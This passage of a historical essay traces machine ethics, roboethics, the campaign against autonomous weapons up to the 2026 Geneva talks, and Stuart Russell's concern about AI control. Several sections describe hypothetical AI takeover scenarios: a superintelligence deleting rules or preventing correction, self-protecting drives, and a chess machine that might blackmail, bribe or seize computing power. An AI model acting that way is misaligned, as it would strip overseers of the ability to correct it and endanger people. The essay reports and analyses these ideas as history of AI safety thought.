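- A full ethical agent judges a wide variety of situations and can often justify its judgements, as an ordinary adult can.

These steps are very unequal. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, writes that engineers are only just beginning to build explicit agents. He sees "a huge gulf" between these and full agents, because full agents would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

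Moor's scheme ranks machines by their grasp of ethics and leaves out how much power they have. A program that runs an electrical grid could kill thousands of people even if it is only an ethical impact agent. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with power, since he feared a machine that nobody could correct, however well it could discuss its principles.

Most machine ethicists aimed for explicit agents, partly because such a machine could defend a decision by citing a principle. They disagreed about where the principles should come from. In a top-down design, the programmer picks an ethical theory and turns it into instructions. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to behave from examples or by trial and error. Marcello Guarini, for instance, trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted household robots to search the web for what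 people usually think of an action, because they thought imitating millions of people might be safer than obeying a few ethicists.

Anderson and colleagues had tried the top-down approach first, with a program named Jeremy after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user enters how pleasant each possible action would be for each person affected, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total.

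The arithmetic is easy, but it can give repugnant answers. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing another, and every outcome is very likely, which carries a weight of 0.8. If each survival scores 2 and each death −2, killing the one patient scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4 and sparing him scores −6.4, so Jeremy would recommend the killing. Most ethicists reject this kind of utilitarianism because of such cases, as did Anderson and colleagues.

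### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

Their next program, MedEthEx, mixed the two approaches. It took its duties from medical ethics and followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger one can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. MedEthEx was meant to learn this from cases on which ethicists agree.

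The program handles one dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets separate scores for preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the duty fully satisfied). Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the patient decided freely and with a proper understanding, and +1 if not. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy.

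These scores allow 18 cases, and Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four. In each cell below, the score for accepting comes before the score for trying again.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, for long-held religious reasons | −2, +2 | −2, +2 | +2, −1 | Accept |
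| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, apparently out of depression | 0, 0 | −2, +2 | +1, −1 | Try again |

The learning program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. It then looks for conditions that hold for every correct choice and for none of the same choices reversed. It found four, and an action is preferable if it meets any one of them:

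1. It leads by at least 3 on autonomy.
2. It trails by no more than 1 on preventing harm, 3 on doing good and 1 on autonomy.
3. It leads by at least 1 on preventing harm and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.
4. It leads by at least 3 on doing good and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.

For the man who refuses the antibiotic, accepting his decision scores 3 points higher on autonomy than challenging it (2 − (−1) = 3). That meets the first condition, so the health worker should accept his decision, even though he will probably die. Under the rule, health workers should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

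The rule gives one answer in each of the 18 cases. In the nine where the refusal is fully autonomous, the answer is always to accept it. In the other nine, the answer is to accept in two cases and to try again in seven.

Anderson and colleagues said that giving each duty a fixed weight would not be expressive enough, and their cases support this. The chemotherapy case requires the weights for preventing harm and doing good to add up to more than the weight for autonomy. The antibiotic case requires four times that sum to be less than three times the weight for autonomy, so no positive weights can satisfy both cases.

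The result is weak evidence, though, because the antibiotic case was one of the four whose answers the program received in training. Anderson and colleagues reported no trial in which outside ethicists judged the other fourteen. People also do the scoring, which involves most of the moral difficulty. If a doctor decides that the religious patient is not choosing quite freely, accepting the decision scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2. Trying again then trails by only 2 on autonomy and leads by 4 on preventing harm, so the third condition applies and the program reverses its advice.

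Anderson and colleagues knew that an advisory program was a modest start. They chose it partly because it could leave the hard cases to people, and they expected machines that act on ethical principles themselves to be much more contentious.

### Would the rules hold for a superintelligence?

The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows took these assumptions to pieces at a conference in Tokyo in October 2009. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, granted that machine ethicists described the near future well. But they identified four assumptions that might fail for a machine of human-level ability or more:

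- People design the machine, and it cannot redesign itself. If it could, it would need goals that it had no wish to change.
- People are more powerful than the machine, so they can give it reasons to cooperate. A more powerful machine would have to want what people want for its own sake.
- Engineers can test the machine in conditions like those in which it will work. A machine that behaves well while it is weak may behave disastrously once it knows more and can do more.
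- Engineers improve the machine step by step, under supervision. An intelligence explosion might leave them no time.

MedEthEx depends on that last assumption. Its rule also applies to cases beyond those it learned from, and its designers were willing to trust the rule in those cases until someone produced a counterexample. That is sensible for a program that advises nurses, but if a machine could prevent people from correcting it, its first serious mistake might be permanent.

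In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) made the case at greater length with a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles people give it, exactly and for ever. If they tell it to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. If they tell it to minimise human suffering, it may painlessly kill everybody.

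Muehlhauser and Helm thought rules would do no better. A superintelligence would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and might delete it or build another machine without it. If the rule is one of its goals, somebody has to define "harm" and "human" exactly. Learning from cases is risky too, because the machine may learn a coincidental pattern. In their example, which may be apocryphal, an army neural network seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

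They did not apply this test to MedEthEx. They listed Ross's duties, citing Anderson and colleagues, among the theories they had no space to examine, and invited readers to test those themselves. MedEthEx would probably fail, because its rule ranks two actions that someone has already scored, and a superintelligence could think of options that no ethicist had scored. The most drastic action MedEthEx can recommend is asking a patient again. However, nobody had proposed using it to run the world, so the objection applies to a much later stage of the Andersons' plans.

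Machine ethicists mostly disputed the premise. Allen wrote in the *New York Times* in December 2011 that he was sceptical about the singularity and that friendly AI would need considerable scientific progress first. Selmer Bringsjord, who wanted to use formal logic to prove that a robot would take only permitted actions, co-wrote a chapter called "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", meaning that such belief rests on faith. Such doubt is a fair reason for someone worried about hospital robots to work on those first, but it doesn't refute Muehlhauser and Helm's claim about what would happen if such a machine existed.

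The Andersons had come closer to the real disagreement in 2007, when they considered the fear that a machine might start out ethical and later act in its own interest. Following the philosopher Eric Dietrich, they replied that people may be selfish because their ancestors had to compete to survive, and that machines need not inherit this. But if Omohundro was right in 2008 about self-protecting machines, a machine could be dangerous without inheriting selfishness, and the Andersons' reassurance fails.

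### Who cited whom

The earliest known link between the two groups is a 2003 volume that included Bostrom's paperclip example. Iva Smit, who co-edited it and published an article on machine morality with Wallach and Allen in 2008, had therefore very likely read one of the network's central texts two years before the symposium. But Waldrop, Gips, and the team of Allen, Varner and Zinser had all written before 2003, so this link can't explain where the field came from.

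Shared sources are easier to find. The Andersons had read Joy by 2007. MedEthEx uses reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Muehlhauser and Helm relied on the same idea when they suggested giving a superintelligence the values people would hold if they knew more and had thought longer. They also quote a 1982 proposal by Good for a machine that would study many examples of behaviour people call ethical and derive general theories from them. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion, had therefore suggested something much like MedEthEx 24 years before it appeared.

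The network seems to have initiated most of the contact with machine ethicists. Shulman and colleagues cited the Andersons, Guarini, and Wallach, Allen and Smit in 2009. Muehlhauser and Helm went further and used "machine ethics" as a name for their own problem. Muehlhauser shared their chapter on LessWrong as *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'* and thanked someone called Kevin for suggesting he submit an abstract to the book's editors.

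By 2012 at the latest, machine ethicists and writers in the rationalist network were citing each other. The philosopher Steve Torrance cited Yudkowsky's papers of 2001 and 2008 and wrote that the possibility of such AI made work on machine ethics more urgent. *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, includes a chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm with a response by Jordi Vallverdú. It also includes responses by Allen to Yudkowsky and by Allen and Wallach to Omohundro.

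The introduction to this book, which Moor wrote with three others, calls the consequences of greater-than-human intelligence "profound, and conceivably dire for humanity as we know it". He may have become more worried since 2006, or he may only have been introducing other people's essays. Torrance's remark is clearer evidence that the network's arguments affected a machine ethicist, though it shows him adding a reason for work he already favoured. There is no sign that contact with machine ethicists made anyone in the network less worried about superintelligence.

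### Machine ethics in 2025 and 2026

Moor's categories are still in use, including by some people who write about law. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether they still fit machines covered by the European Union's AI Act and its planned liability rules. This legal use is quite different from the hope of building explicit ethical agents. AI companies now shape the behaviour of language models with human judgements and, in some cases, written principles, combining the bottom-up and top-down approaches that Wallach and Allen described. But these techniques came mainly from machine learning, and the field founded in 2005 contributed little to them.

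### What machine ethicists believed, and when

The table compares the field up to 2009 with the Singularity Institute's position on Friendly AI.

| Claim | Machine ethicists | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines may exceed human intelligence | Not needed for their argument | Central |
| People could lose control of them | 2000, in a limited form: machines acting on their own could do harm | Yes, perhaps permanently |
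| This could end humanity | Not a claim the field made | Yes |
| There is a specific reason to expect it | 2000, for harm only: a machine may not recognise the harm it does | Badly chosen goals, pursued by a machine that improves itself |
| Research that starts now could help | 1987 | Yes |

Neither Waldrop in 1987 nor Allen, Varner and Zinser in 2000 had any known contact with the network. They independently reached the claim that research could help and a modest version of the claim about control. None of them argued that AI might end humanity, so their work is not independent support for that view. The first known link with the network dates from 2003, and the first known debate from 2009.

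## Robot ethics and the campaign against autonomous weapons

While machine ethicists asked how a robot should behave, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio was more concerned with the people who build and use robots. In January 2004 he chaired a two-day symposium on the subject at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, and called it "roboethics". Veruggio and Operto write in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (2010) that the word was not then in any encyclopedia or on Google. In 2014, diplomats in Geneva were discussing what to do about weapons that choose their own targets.

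### Veruggio's roboethics

*The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) argued that roboticists should face the ethics of their work sooner than nuclear physicists and genetic engineers, who had done so only after alarming events. Veruggio had invited engineers, philosophers, lawyers and sociologists to Sanremo. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted their views into three groups, none of which was about superintelligence. Some thought their work was purely technical and carried no social responsibility. Others cared about short-term questions, such as whether robots would respect social conventions. A few took a long-term view, by which Cerqui meant concern about the gap between rich and poor countries.

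Veruggio knew of the larger fears. He quoted Bill Joy and Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist and peace campaigner who had warned of thinking robots that copy themselves. For a more hopeful view he quoted J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute, who argued that people have a duty to build machines morally better than themselves. Veruggio found such questions justified, "although sometimes put down in a very dramatic way". So by April 2005 he had read at least one member of the broad network, but he explained his own concern by comparison with physics and genetics and did not rely on Hall.

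The European Robotics Research Network then paid for a meeting in Genoa in early 2006, and more than 50 people contributed to the resulting *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006). They looked only ten years ahead, considered it premature to discuss robots with consciousness or free will, and instead examined the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users. Their reference list nonetheless includes Moravec, Kurzweil, Drexler and the article in which Bostrom told the paperclip story, so at least one of them had evidently come across the case for worrying about superintelligence.

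Veruggio and his colleagues' page on military robots anticipates much of the later debate. The benefits they listed included fewer dead soldiers and unemotional behaviour, "potentially more ethical than humans". The problems included robots' inability to cope with the complexity of a battlefield, unpredictable behaviour caused by machine learning, and the question of who is liable for a robot's crimes. They listed these points without arguing for them. They recommended only public debate, more awareness among scientists with military funding, and working groups on compliance with international rules, and did not ask for a ban. They also remarked that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet faced a dramatic ethical case.

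### Sharkey's warnings

By August 2007 the United States had armed robots in Iraq. That month Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield who was known in Britain as a judge on the television contest *Robot Wars*, wrote in the Guardian that the world was sleepwalking towards robots that decide whom to kill. He called for international legislation. Ray Kurzweil's website published a digest of the article, *Robot wars are a reality* (Kurzweil Library, 2007). Kurzweil's readers could therefore have learned of Sharkey's worry within days, but the digest is not evidence that Sharkey got it from them.

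Sharkey's reason for concern was almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's. He complained that armies were about to give decisions about human life to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". The armed robots in Iraq still had human operators, so he was warning about future robots that would make these decisions themselves. *The grim reality of robots at war* (Sharkey, 2008) cites the American defence act for 2001, in which Congress set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

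In February 2008 he told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, that terrorists might build such weapons too. Robot parts were getting cheaper, and Times Higher Education quoted him as saying that building one "wouldn't require a lot of skill". The Register was less impressed. Its article *AI prof* (2008) ran under the headline "The robot terrorists are coming! Aiee!" and called the speech his latest "robopocalypse warning".

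### Who answers for the killing?

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, published "Killer Robots" in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in the same year as Sharkey's first warning. He imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow argued that with the machine there may be nobody to try:

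1. People can fight a war justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the only candidates are its designers, the officer who sent it out, and the machine itself.
3. The designers are not to blame if they warned that the machine would make choices they could not predict.
4. The officer is not to blame for a choice that his orders did not determine.
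5. The machine cannot be to blame, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
6. Nobody can therefore answer for the killing, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

In 2004, another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, had called the general problem with learning machines a "responsibility gap", and people now use his phrase for Sparrow's argument too.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. An officer who deploys a weapon he knows is unpredictable seems responsible for taking the risk. Sparrow considered the comparison with artillery, where an officer is held responsible for shells that go astray. He replied that a shell does not choose its target, and that blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choices.

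That reply works only for a fairly sophisticated machine. If a weapon cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, whoever sends it into a village is negligent. The gap in responsibility arises only when a machine can make real choices but is not the kind of thing anyone can punish. Sparrow and Sharkey both wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of war, but Sparrow's argument is strongest for machines that nobody had built, and Sharkey's for crude ones.

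### Telling fighters from civilians

Sharkey relied on the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering. He argued that robots could not do this, so using them to choose targets would be unlawful. He told Scientific American that robots would struggle to tell friend from foe even in ideal conditions, and the magazine added that computers still could not pick out a cow in a barnyard. Sharkey proposed a global ban until robots could comply with the rules.

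Computers can now recognise a cow, and arguments based on what machines can't do get weaker as machines improve. But recognising objects is only part of choosing a lawful target. The laws of war define a civilian mainly as somebody who does not belong to the armed forces, which a person's appearance may not show. A man with a rifle may be a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock. The attacker must also judge whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a camera can't measure that. Soldiers often get both judgements wrong too, so better machines might eventually do as well as people.

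### Dignity and the threshold for war

Some critics objected even to an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake. In 2012 and 2013, Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, and Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued that taking a life is acceptable only if a person has considered the victim as a human being and decided that the death is necessary. A machine can match a pattern, but it doesn't understand what death is. In their view, using one to kill people therefore wrongs them, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot them.

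The difficulty for the dignity argument is that gunners who shell a map reference don't consider their victims individually either. A defender can reply that somebody at least decided to fire at that place, but somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon. The argument needs to explain how specific the human decision has to be. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that, if the machine would kill fewer bystanders, a ban would let some people die so that others are not killed by a machine.

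Sharkey also worried that robots would make it easier to start wars. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), he placed robots at the end of a long series of weapons, from stones and bows to cannon and aerial bombing, that separated fighters from the people they killed. If leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers may die, using robots removes one reason to hesitate. Veruggio had similarly written in 2005 that war would be "far less costly" if nobody had to worry about human life.

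If autonomous weapons are worrying because they protect soldiers, then so is anything else that protects them, including body armour, and few people want soldiers to have worse armour. Remotely piloted drones also keep their own side safe. Autonomy makes it possible to use far more drones at once. One person can fly only a few, but a government could send out thousands that fly themselves.

### Arkin's reply

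Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sat on the committee on roboethics that an international engineers' society set up in 2004. He then worked out, with US Army funding, how a robot might obey the laws of war, and he suspected that it could do so better than people. Fewer than half of the American soldiers and marines surveyed in Iraq in 2006 agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. A robot would not want revenge for a dead friend. It would not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire until it was sure.

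Arkin's design puts an "ethical governor" between the robot's decision to shoot and its weapon. The governor checks each proposed attack against prohibitions from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. It allows an attack only if no prohibition applies and the robot has orders to engage that kind of target. It then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to bystanders, and holds fire if even that harm is too great for the target's military value. Another component, which Arkin modelled on guilt, disables weapons after the robot does more damage than it predicted.

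The governor is only as good as the information it gets. If the robot has labelled a shepherd as a fighter, the governor's prohibitions won't protect him. Arkin also compared real soldiers, with their known crimes, to robots that did not yet exist. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, added in 2012 that feelings restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd out of pity, while a dictator's robots would follow the order. If the threshold argument is right, even a real improvement in conduct might not reduce total civilian deaths, since a weapon that halves the deaths in each war saves nobody overall if it doubles the number of wars.

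Arkin and Sharkey were fairly close in their early statements. Arkin opposed using autonomous weapons until they could do better than soldiers, and he supported a moratorium. Sharkey also originally proposed a ban that would last only until robots could comply with the law. They disagreed about how likely that was. The dignity argument, by contrast, applies however well the machines perform.

### From four academics to the United Nations

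In the summer of 2009 Sharkey told reporters that the military had "a strange view of AI", according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). That September Sharkey, Sparrow, Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in Sheffield. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that included Human Rights Watch and Sharkey's committee, launched publicly in London in April 2013.

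The campaigners had a precedent in a similar coalition that persuaded most governments to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s. Jody Williams, who shared a Nobel Peace Prize for that work, joined the new campaign. Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Arkin and Sharkey both spoke there. The parties to this treaty decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

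### The 2015 letter and *Slaughterbots*

The network publicly joined the campaign in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, released an open letter from AI and robotics researchers at a conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories included Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Russell had become involved in the subject through an email from Human Rights Watch. The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons could be feasible within years, and predicted an arms race that would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they would be cheap and need no rare materials. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

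The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the campaigners. Article 36, a British group in the coalition, had introduced it in 2013. The shared wording suggests that on this subject the ideas passed from the campaign to the network. Most of the letter's argument had also been made before. Sharkey had predicted a robot arms race in 2007 and warned about cheap parts and terrorists a few months later.

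The institute and Russell returned to the same fear in *Slaughterbots*, a short film they released in November 2017 during a meeting of the Geneva talks. In the film, drones small enough to sit on a hand use face recognition to find their victims, and each carries enough explosive to pierce a skull. Unknown attackers use swarms of them to kill politicians of one party and then students. At the end, Russell says that the film combines technologies that already exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, objected that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones as weapons of terror. He also argued that people would find defences, perhaps as simple as a net. Russell and his colleagues answered that defences might fail and that arms makers were already developing small armed drones.

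Nothing in the film needs to be more intelligent than a person. The letter and the film are therefore evidence that people from the network took up a concern others had already developed, not that campaigners adopted the network's views about superintelligence.

### The talks in late 2026

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* said that armies had begun to deploy autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. In September, experts from the treaty's members agreed on a text that defined the weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges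 UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

The treaty's review conference, which takes place every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Amnesty International, the campaign and Human Rights Watch wanted it to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, who included the European Union and civil society groups.

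Most of the argument was then about which verb to use. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account is based on conversations in the corridors. But Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also attributed the weaker text to Russian opposition. It reported that about 100 countries had supported binding rules and listed the United States and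 Israel among the opponents.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to hold two more years of talks. The experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the campaign calling the mandate "watered-down". In the same article, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talk for the 14th year.

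The text leaves a treaty possible, as Nakamitsu says, but any of the 128 parties can still block one in 2028. Some observers therefore want to move the talks elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s.

Some campaigners now sound more like people in the network. Before the conference, an official at Human Rights Watch spoke of the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, but by 2026 the word "existential" was too common for anyone to tell from her use of it where she got it. Her organisation listed the dangers as unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a lack of accountability, none of which requires a machine to escape human control permanently.

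### Sharkey on superintelligence

Sharkey rejected the comparison with intelligent machines that turn on their makers. In *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped*, a column about *Losing Humanity*, Sharkey (2012) wrote that the weapons were not Terminators and that there was "not even a whiff of Skynet", the computer system that tries to destroy humanity in the Terminator films. That remark was only about the weapons, but in a 2009 interview with *New Scientist* he had said more broadly that he saw no evidence that machines were close to sentience. He feared that people who believed in intelligent machines would trust stupid ones to care for the old and fight wars. A machine could be superintelligent without being sentient, so this does not refute Yudkowsky. But it makes Sharkey a poor source to cite for the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, even though newspapers reported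 him as warning of a threat to humanity.

From 2004, Veruggio argued that starting work immediately could help. By 2006 he and his colleagues had added a modest version of the claim about control, that learning could make robots unpredictable. They mentioned machines more intelligent than people as an ambition of robotics but did not warn about them. Their first known link with the network is the quotation from Hall in 2005. In 2007 Sharkey warned that people were giving up control over killing, and he objected specifically because the machines were too stupid for the job. He wanted laws more than research. Neither he nor Sparrow had any known contact with the network by then, and the first documented cooperation between the network and the campaign was in 2015. None of the three argued that AI would end humanity.

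## Stuart Russell: concern that grew in stages

A 2013 email from Human Rights Watch drew Stuart Russell into the campaign against autonomous weapons, according to Time. That concern therefore came from outside the network. His worry about superintelligence is older and harder to trace. He held part of it before the Singularity Institute existed and developed another part only after reading Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

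Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook in the field, and have revised it three times since 1995. The editions are useful evidence of what they were willing to tell students at each date. Russell reveals more of his own thinking in his popular book and interviews, but these came after he had become known for his concern.

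### A question from a novel

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), Russell traced his interest to the 1980s, when he had just moved from Birmingham to Berkeley and was reading David Lodge's novels about academics who move between fictional versions of the two places. In *Small World*, a young man at a conference asks a panel of famous literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the question unsettles them. Russell thought one could ask the leaders of AI a similar question: "What if you succeed?" These leaders wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people, but had hardly considered what would happen if they did.

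The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell later said that they mentioned possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. Nobody can check when he first had this thought, but he was asking the question at least five years before Yudkowsky had an institute, and there is no sign that he was in touch with the extropians.

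In *Defining Intelligence*, a talk for the website Edge, Russell (2017) recalled that in 1994 he could see that success in AI might cause mass unemployment, and that people might have trouble controlling machines smarter than themselves. He suggested imagining a gorilla that asks whether its ancestors should have produced humans. But he acknowledged that he did not at that time "have a good understanding of why exactly we would fail" to keep control. He pointed out that the comparison is inexact because gorillas did not design humans. People will design the machines, so anyone who expects people to lose control needs to explain what will go wrong with the design.

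Russell's admission is believable because it does not flatter him. By 2017 he ran a research centre devoted to the control of AI, and it would have suited him to claim he had understood the problem from the start.

Russell probably got the basic worry from popular culture. In the same talk he mentioned *2001* and *Star Trek*, and said the idea of machines getting out of control had been around for "donkey's years". Even so, he was optimistic about technology as a young man. His first doctoral supervisor at Stanford, Doug Lenat, was building a learning program called Eurisko that Lenat hoped could grow to any level of intelligence, and Russell liked the ambition. His early worry was therefore independent of the network, but it probably came from films and television that almost everybody in the network had also seen.

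In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that few people in the field wanted to think about AI's long-term effects. This too is a later recollection, recorded in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes by GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism.

### What the third edition told students

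The third edition of the textbook went on sale in 2009 with a 2010 copyright date. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a blog post of October 2013, quotes much of what it said about danger. Russell and Norvig gave one or two paragraphs each to risks such as unemployment and a loss of accountability. They then spent three and a half pages on the possibility that AI's success might mean the end of the human race. They gave three reasons why an AI system might be more dangerous than other software:

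1. It may misjudge the situation. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
2. Somebody may give it the wrong utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes. If its task is to minimise human suffering, and people find ways to suffer even in paradise, the best plan is to end the human race as soon as possible.
3. As it learns, it may come to behave in ways nobody intended.

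They considered unintended learning the most serious of these and introduced it with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. They then summarised a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky on designing a Friendly AI. They also reported Omohundro's suggestion, from the same year, that even a chess program could endanger society, and Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a machine built to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

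By 2009, Russell had co-written a page of specific reasons for concern, and he had read at least two people from the network who had given such reasons. He may have seen the danger of a wrong utility function on his own, since he worked with utility functions daily. The example about suffering also appeared in the textbook about three years before Muehlhauser and Helm used much the same example in their genie story, so the network may have borrowed it from him. But the dates can't rule out influence on Russell, and Norvig may have written the passage.

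Most of the discussion consisted of other people's views. Russell and Norvig (2020) made the argument themselves in the introduction to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a chess machine able to act beyond the board might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent was thinking, or seize extra computing power. The third edition had presented the dangerous chess program as Omohundro's hypothesis, so its inclusion in their own argument is fairly good evidence that Omohundro influenced how Russell came to explain the danger.

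### Conviction in 2013

Russell wrote that by 2010 many people, most of them outside AI research, had started to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing. He wrote that by 2013 he had become convinced that this was "possibly the most important question facing humanity". So he did not claim to have been concerned before they were.

In November 2013 he gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to an audience of mostly retired people. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future:

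- Everyone dies, for example from an asteroid or a pandemic.
- Everyone lives for ever.
- People invent faster-than-light travel.
- A superior alien civilisation visits.
- People invent superintelligent AI.

He chose AI because it could help with the first three and would resemble the fourth but was more likely. He then asked how people would react to a message that aliens would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and contrasted that with their calm about superintelligence. He said success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". That line appeared in print the following April, in an article he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, so at least this part of the talk does not depend on his memory.

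Russell remembered Dulwich as the first time he tried out these ideas in public, but MIRI had already reported in October that he had organised a panel on the impact of AI at a major research conference that year and shown slides of his own. He may have meant his first attempt with a lay audience. The panel included Joanna Bryson, who had argued in 1998 that fears about AI were misdirected, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute.

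The February 2014 notes suggest why he had become more worried. He told GiveWell that the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because many areas of AI were advancing rapidly and companies could earn billions from small improvements. Those reasons came from watching his own field, and they explain why he thought the problem was urgent but not how he had learned what the problem was.

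Russell also concluded from the history of nuclear physics that experts' confidence that something won't happen is a poor reason not to prepare for it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The comparison exaggerates how suddenly AI might arrive, and Russell accepted in his 2017 talk that AI needed several breakthroughs, whereas Szilard had needed only one. De Garis and Veruggio had also compared AI or robotics with nuclear physics, but the history is so well known that the similarity isn't evidence of borrowing.

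### Bostrom, a student and the grants

The GiveWell notes are also the clearest early evidence of Russell's sources. He said nobody knew how to write a utility function for a machine without risking that it would make unacceptable decisions. Training the machine with rewards might not avoid the difficulty, because somebody still has to define when it gets a reward. According to the notes, the "paperclip argument" in Bostrom's work applied to both methods. GiveWell compiled the notes, so the reference to Bostrom's argument could have come from its staff. But Russell also suggested consulting Bostrom, and was by then an adviser to the Cambridge research centre that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded.

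So Russell very probably knew Bostrom's argument by February 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later that year, too late to be the source of Russell's concern. In the same conversation, Russell described the people who had worried about advanced machines for years as science-fiction writers and a fringe of the AI community, usually without strong technical credentials. He doesn't sound like a follower there, although a professor who wanted his colleagues to listen had reason to keep his distance.

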